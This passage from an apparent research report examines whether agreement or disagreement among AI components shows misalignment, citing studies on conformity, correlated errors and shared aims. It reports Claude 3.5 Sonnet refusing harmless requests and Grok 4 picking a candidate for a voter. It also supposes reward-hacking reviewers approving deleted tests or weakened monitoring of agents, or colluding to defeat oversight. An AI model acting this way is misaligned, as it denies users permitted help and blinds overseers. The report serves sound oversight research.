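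Aumann's theorem does not apply to these disagreements, because they are about values. The twelve models also never received each other's answers, so they had no chance to converge.

It is doubtful that such answers even reveal stable priorities. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, then gave them dilemmas in which those values conflicted. When the models could answer the general questions with "equal preference" or "depends", they did so 48 to 100 percent of the time. Excluding those answers made the rest better predictors of what the models chose in dilemmas where they had to take a side. For one Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the models could also decline to take sides in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Two models that are forced to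 choose may therefore appear to have opposing values when neither has a firm preference.

### Models that stand apart from the rest

Zhang and colleagues also identified outliers, counting a model as an outlier on a request if its score differed by at least four points from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. This is closer to what someone looking for a misaligned component would want, because it singles out a particular model.

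Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were outliers most often, for opposite reasons. When an undecided voter demanded to know whom to vote for, Grok 4 named Kamala Harris, which the researchers considered a clear case of misalignment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to refuse requests that other models thought harmless. It was one of three Claude models that would not simply write a short sorting function for a student with homework due the next day, and one of three that declined to write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's dead father.

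These examples show that being an outlier can be a sign of a real fault, but it doesn't show what kind. The examples were hand-picked, so we don't know what share of outliers were misbehaving. An outlier may even be the only model that is right. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues think this broke the specification's rule about presenting any point of view. If they are right, a sixth model that wrote the essay would have been the outlier and the only one to comply.

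### Why one disagreement is weak evidence

Even if disagreement is more common when a component is misaligned, it may still usually have another cause. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that one of two components is misaligned. To illustrate, let them disagree on a given question 60 percent of the time if one is misaligned and 30 percent of the time if neither is. After a disagreement, the chance that one is misaligned is

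(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.006 / 0.303,

or about 2 percent. The disagreement doubles the odds, but 98 times out of 100 the explanation lies elsewhere. An operator who shut down a component after every disagreement would almost always be punishing an innocent cause.

A long record could be much more informative. If these rates applied independently to every question, two components that disagreed on 24 of 40 questions would have about a 96 percent chance of including a misaligned one. But the questions are unlikely to be independent. A single ambiguous instruction, or a document that only one component has read, could produce all 24 disagreements, which would then provide little more evidence than one disagreement.

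### Checks that would make it stronger

The operator can learn more by ruling out the innocent causes one at a time. Rerunning each component shows whether the disagreement was chance, and rewriting the instructions shows whether it was a misunderstanding. The operator can then give both components everything that either has seen and ask them again. Suppose the disagreement persists after these steps in half of the cases where a component is misaligned and in 5 percent of the others. Then a disagreement that persists raises the chance of misalignment from 2 percent to about 17 percent.

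That 5 percent may be too low for models that differ in training. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had pairs of models discuss questions they disagreed on. One pair, from the GLM and Kimi families, often reached agreement within two turns, but sometimes never did because the models were stuck on wrong beliefs. Models that reinforce their first opinions, as the Martingale Score suggests many do, would be especially prone to getting stuck. If the gap survived in 25 percent of the innocent cases, the chance of misalignment would rise only to about 4 percent.

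Even eventual agreement is only partly reassuring. In the same study, GPT-4o and a Claude model always ended in agreement, but largely because GPT-4o gave way easily. A component can conform without being given a good reason, so it is safer to compare the answers each component produces alone from the pooled information.

The reasons that components give can help identify why they disagree. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, distinguish two kinds of disagreement. If components describe a case differently and reach different verdicts, the case may be unclear or some information may be missing. If they describe it the same way but still reach different verdicts, they probably weigh the same considerations differently. The second kind is more relevant to misalignment because it is closer to a difference in aims.

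Wawer and Chudziak used five copies of one model to moderate online comments. One was told to focus on harm, and the others on context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a comment and explained why. A program then measured how similar the explanations were. Wawer and Chudziak compared the results for 600 comments with how much human readers had disagreed about them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

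| | Copies mostly agree on the verdict | Copies disagree on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Different reasons | 0.35 | 0.75 |

People disagreed much more about comments that divided the copies. Among those comments, they disagreed about as much whether or not the copies had given similar reasons. In a larger test with 1,000 comments, Wawer and Chudziak (2026, *Knowing When to Escalate*) tried to pick out the quarter that people disagreed about most. Adding the reasons to the verdicts improved their score modestly, from 0.66 to 0.72, on the measure that Gorbett and Jana used.

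Wawer and Chudziak list missing context, gaps in knowledge, sensitivity to prompt wording, random variation and competing values as possible causes of disagreement, but they do not claim to have found the cause of any particular one. In their experiment, the copies weighed priorities differently because of the instructions they were given, so even a real difference in priorities was not a sign of misalignment. The similarity score also measures only what the explanations are about. Two copies could mention the same facts and draw opposite conclusions from them, and a component trying to hide its aim could write an explanation much like the others.

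Which questions divide the components may be more revealing than how many disagreements there are. Suppose several components review changes to a company's software, and one of them approves changes that weaken the monitoring of AI agents far more often than the others do, but agrees with them on all other changes. Sampling noise and general overconfidence are poor explanations, because they should affect both kinds of change. Unclear instructions about monitoring could still explain the pattern, and the operator can test that by rewriting the instructions. If the pattern remains when every component has the same clear instructions and the same information, the operator has a much better reason to investigate that component than any number of scattered disagreements would provide.

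## Why agreement between AI components does not show that they are aligned

Suppose all the AI components that review a company's software changes approve a change that weakens the monitoring of AI agents. An operator who looks only for disagreement has nothing to investigate. The change may be harmless. But one component may have had a reason to object but gone along with the others, or all of them may have made the same mistake. Their one-word verdicts may have left out something important, or they may share an aim the company never intended.

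### Components that give in to the majority

The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people sometimes accept an obviously wrong answer when everyone else in the room gives it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) ran a similar experiment on four fairly small language models. They wanted to know what remains of a model's original reasoning when it changes its answer, so they used questions with an unstated premise. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions.

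Ni and Zou first had the model answer alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. The experiment used only facts the model knew and questions it had just answered correctly.

Ni and Zou then looked for the original premise inside the models that had given in. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity partway through a model's computation into words the model is ready to produce. The score in the table is how much more often the original premise was among the lens's top 100 candidates than an unrelated premise was, so 0.85 means 85 percentage points more often. In a second version, they hid the model's first answer from it.

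| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, first answer visible | Premise score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

A model can answer "Rome" while its internal activity still represents Spain. Ni and Zou caution that a represented premise is not a belief. The scores with the first answer hidden suggest that the question alone may be enough to activate the representation of Spain. There is some evidence that the premise still matters in the two Qwen models. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened it, the smaller model returned to its original answer in 41 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for an unrelated premise. The same intervention had no effect in Gemma or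 Llama.

A low score does not show that a model has dropped the premise, either. When a coordinator ordered four models to give a particular answer regardless of what they thought, the score fell almost to zero for three of them, even though they had just answered correctly.

An AI component can reasonably give in when three equally reliable peers have separately reached the same answer, because they are usually right. But an operator who then counts four independent votes for that answer is counting the peers' evidence twice, since the fourth component changed its answer because of theirs.

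Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, worked out when a team can recover from this. Imagine a large team in which only a few agents have the right answer. In each round, each of these agents hides its dissent and states the majority's answer with probability c. An agent that does so also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up instead, some agents reconsider, and the number with the right answer rises by γ on average. The correct minority therefore grows if

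(1 − c)γ > ca,

which is the same as

c < γ/(γ + a).

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the minority shrinks when agents hide their dissent more than about 55 percent of the time. If they hide it 40 percent of the time, the minority gains 0.36 members and loses 0.20 for each current member, so it grows by 16 percent a round. At 70 percent, it gains 0.18 and loses 0.35, and soon disappears.

Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine models on tasks where each agent held different clues. In every round, they also asked each agent privately for its answer and told it that nobody would see the reply. Agents hid their dissent less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Teams further above their limit gained less from discussion, though the pattern was unclear on one of the three other sets of tasks.

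Comparing models' public and private answers exposes only some conformity. Models that reason before answering were less likely than others to hide disagreement, but more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private too. They also tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that pointed to the correct one.

Conformity can even hold a whole group in a position that its members do not favour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 copies of one model. They repeatedly picked a copy, told it what all the others supported, and asked which of two opinions it supported. Let m be the share of the group supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. The chance that a copy chose the first was close to

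½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, a copy chooses the first opinion 60 percent of the time. If all the others support the second, it chooses the first less than 3 percent of the time. That is too rare to change the majority, so more than 95 percent of the copies keep supporting the second opinion even though the model leans toward the first. If h is 0.5, the two figures are 88 and 12 percent, and the group soon returns to the first opinion.

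De Marzo and colleagues fitted this formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Gemma 3 27B could get stuck in this way on more than 60 percent of the pairs. For the pair about whether to classify people by the gender they identify with or by biological sex, adding 35 agents that never changed their position was enough to change the position of a group of 50. The group kept its new position after the researchers removed the added agents. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

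De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it has settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split. Their experiment shows that a group can abandon its own leaning, but not that it has gone against what its designers intended. The copies in the group saw only a tally of opinions, without any reasons.

### Components that make the same mistake

Keeping components apart until they have answered prevents conformity, but they can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

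Some of this excess in shared errors is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. The 38 models they studied still shared more errors than chance would explain.

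Better models are not more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among models that judge which of two responses is better. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

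n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

AI models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

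A majority vote does not remove errors that most voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

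Even unanimous answers can be unreliable on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed in the first round. On three sets of questions, 13 to 22 percent of these unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 79 percent on a set written for experts.

Agreement is more reassuring in some subjects than in others. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had separately trained models solve each problem once without seeing one another's work, and measured how often they all gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, but it happened on 3 percent of graduate-level science questions and 14 percent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question. Wrong answers are less likely to match on a mathematics problem, where they can be almost any number,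 than on a multiple-choice test, where they must be one of a few options.

Agreement between reviewers is the weakest evidence when they can only answer "approve" or "reject", because there is only one wrong answer and reviewers who misjudge the same change always agree. The operator could make shared mistakes easier to notice by asking each reviewer to describe what the change does, since reviewers who misunderstand it may describe it differently.

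Models can also agree while breaking their developer's rules, as OpenAI's five models arguably did when they all refused to write the vaccine essay in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The researchers cite a similar case in the specification, where the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. Whether the refusals broke the rules is debatable, because the specification also asks for factual accuracy. The judges rarely found all five models at fault when the models largely agreed, but the judges were also language models and may have missed failures they were inclined to excuse.

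### Verdicts that leave out too much

Components with good aims and sound reasoning can agree on the wrong action because they tell each other too little. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* with an example that needs only three pieces of information.

Call them b₁, b₂ and b₃. Each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. They have to answer a yes-or-no question, and the probability that "yes" is correct is

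0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Alice speaks first, then Bob, then Alice again, and each says only which answer they currently think is more likely. Suppose b₁ is +1. (If it is −1, every probability p becomes 1 − p and the answers are reversed.)

| b₂ (Bob knows) | b₃ (Alice knows) | Probability of "yes", given everything | Best answer | What Alice and Bob say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 95% | Yes | Yes, yes, yes |
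| +1 | −1 | 75% | Yes | Yes, yes, yes |
| −1 | +1 | 45% | No | Yes, yes, yes |
| −1 | −1 | 65% | Yes | Yes, yes, yes |

Alice starts at 70 percent because the terms involving b₂ average to zero, so she says "yes". Bob infers that b₁ is +1. He moves to 85 percent if b₂ is +1 and 55 percent if it is −1, and says "yes" in both cases. Alice therefore learns nothing about b₂ and says "yes" again. The better answer in the third row is "no", so although Alice and Bob never disagree, they settle on the wrong answer a quarter of the time.

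Stating probabilities instead solves the problem. In the third row, Alice says 70 percent and Bob says 55. From this she can tell that b₂ is −1, and she combines it with b₃ to reach 45 percent and the answer "no". Probabilities are not always enough, as in this report's earlier example of the two hidden coins.

In this example, Alice and Bob are correct 70 percent of the time with one-word answers and would be correct 72.5 percent of the time with all the information. The difference is small because the row they get wrong is nearly a toss-up. Using one-word answers could do much more harm if a wrong "yes" were far more damaging than a wrong "no".

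Telling real models to state probabilities does not by itself help them. Shi and colleagues gave pairs of agents a maze to solve, showing each agent half of the map. For three of the four models they tested, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves. When the researchers corrected the probabilities using earlier conversations in which they knew the right move, the success rate at least doubled after four rounds. But for one model, most of that gain came from learning that the right move was nearly always down or right.

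Longer messages did not fix the problem either. When two of the models passed on their full responses, they solved almost no mazes, though one of them could solve more than 85 percent when given the whole map.

### A wrong aim that all the components share

If all the components have the same wrong aim, they may have nothing to disagree about, however well they communicate. Suppose a developer trained a model by rewarding it whenever its software passed the automatic tests, and the model learned to get changes accepted by any means. Copies of the model that review one another's work might all approve a change that deletes a failing test. They could have a common prior, report their beliefs honestly, and satisfy every condition of Aumann's theorem. The theorem is about agents' beliefs, not their aims, and the copies could all correctly believe that deleting the test will get the change accepted.

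Agreement between AI components is evidence that they are aligned only if they are more likely to agree when they are aligned than when they are not. Suppose copies with the right aim agree 90 percent of the time, and copies that share a wrong aim also agree 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even ten thousand agreements would not change the probability that the copies share a wrong aim.

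Misaligned components can be less of a problem when their aims are wrong in different ways. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that a user can sometimes do as well with several misaligned advisers as with one perfectly aligned adviser. Their example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's aims are to help the patient and to get the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug.

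Suppose there are three drugs, each with its own sponsored model. Each model values a prescription at the benefit to the patient, plus 0.3 if the drug is its sponsor's. The average value of each drug across the three models is the benefit to the patient plus 0.1. The extra 0.1 is the same for all three drugs, so the average ranks them exactly as the doctor would.

Collina and colleagues require that some weighted combination of the advisers' aims, with no negative weights, come close to the user's own aims, apart from a constant. The advisers must also compete. Each commits to a way of conversing, knowing that the others are doing the same and that the user will respond as well as possible. When no adviser could gain by changing its approach alone, the user finds the best action, provided that a perfectly aligned adviser could have led the user to it. In another version, the user tries out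 all the advisers and keeps only the best one, which gives each a reason to be useful.

The condition fails when the advisers share a bias. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. None of the three models gets anything extra for that option, so their average favours every drug over no drug by 0.1, and no other positive weighting of the models would remove the bias. The doctor may get good advice about which drug to choose but poor advice about whether the patient needs one. Adding more models with the same kind of sponsor would not help.

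Components could also deliberately coordinate their answers, which would defeat both a search for disagreement and any protection that comes from competition.

### Making disagreement more likely when something is wrong

The simplest precaution is to record each component's answer before it sees the others' answers, as Liu did, and to keep that record after any discussion. The operator can then see which components changed position and ask what new information justified the change. Showing a component its own earlier answer may also help, depending on the model. In Ni and Zou's experiment, this made Qwen3.5-4B far less likely to give in but made Llama more likely to do so.

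Using components with different training reduces shared mistakes, but buying them from different companies does not guarantee that they differ much. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models provided as much evidence as about 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. However, the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies (91.5 against 93.3 percent). Such a mixed group is more useful for flagging possible problems than for deciding which component is right.

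Tieman and Markou offer a way to choose models that are likely to fail differently. They had each model answer 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' answers together. Texts that share many patterns compress well together. After they corrected for how often each character appeared, the least similar pairs of models had about half as many excess shared errors on other tests as the most similar pairs. The relationship was modest overall, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a whole system safer.

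Components should also report how confident they are, and the operator should check those reports against known outcomes. When two reviewers both say "approve", one may be 55 percent confident that the change is safe and the other 95 percent. That difference is worth investigating only if the numbers are calibrated.

The operator can also challenge a unanimous answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it evidence against the answer overturned only 14 to 27 percent of the wrong answers and 3 to 6 percent of the right ones.

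None of these measures would reliably expose an aim that all the components share. To find one, the operator needs cases in which someone outside the system has already decided what the components should do. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share, and the same method can be used to look for a shared aim. The software company could submit changes that it knows would weaken monitoring, mixed in with ordinary ones so that the reviewers cannot easily tell which are tests. If every reviewer approves them, the company has found a fault that comparing the reviewers' answers would not have revealed.
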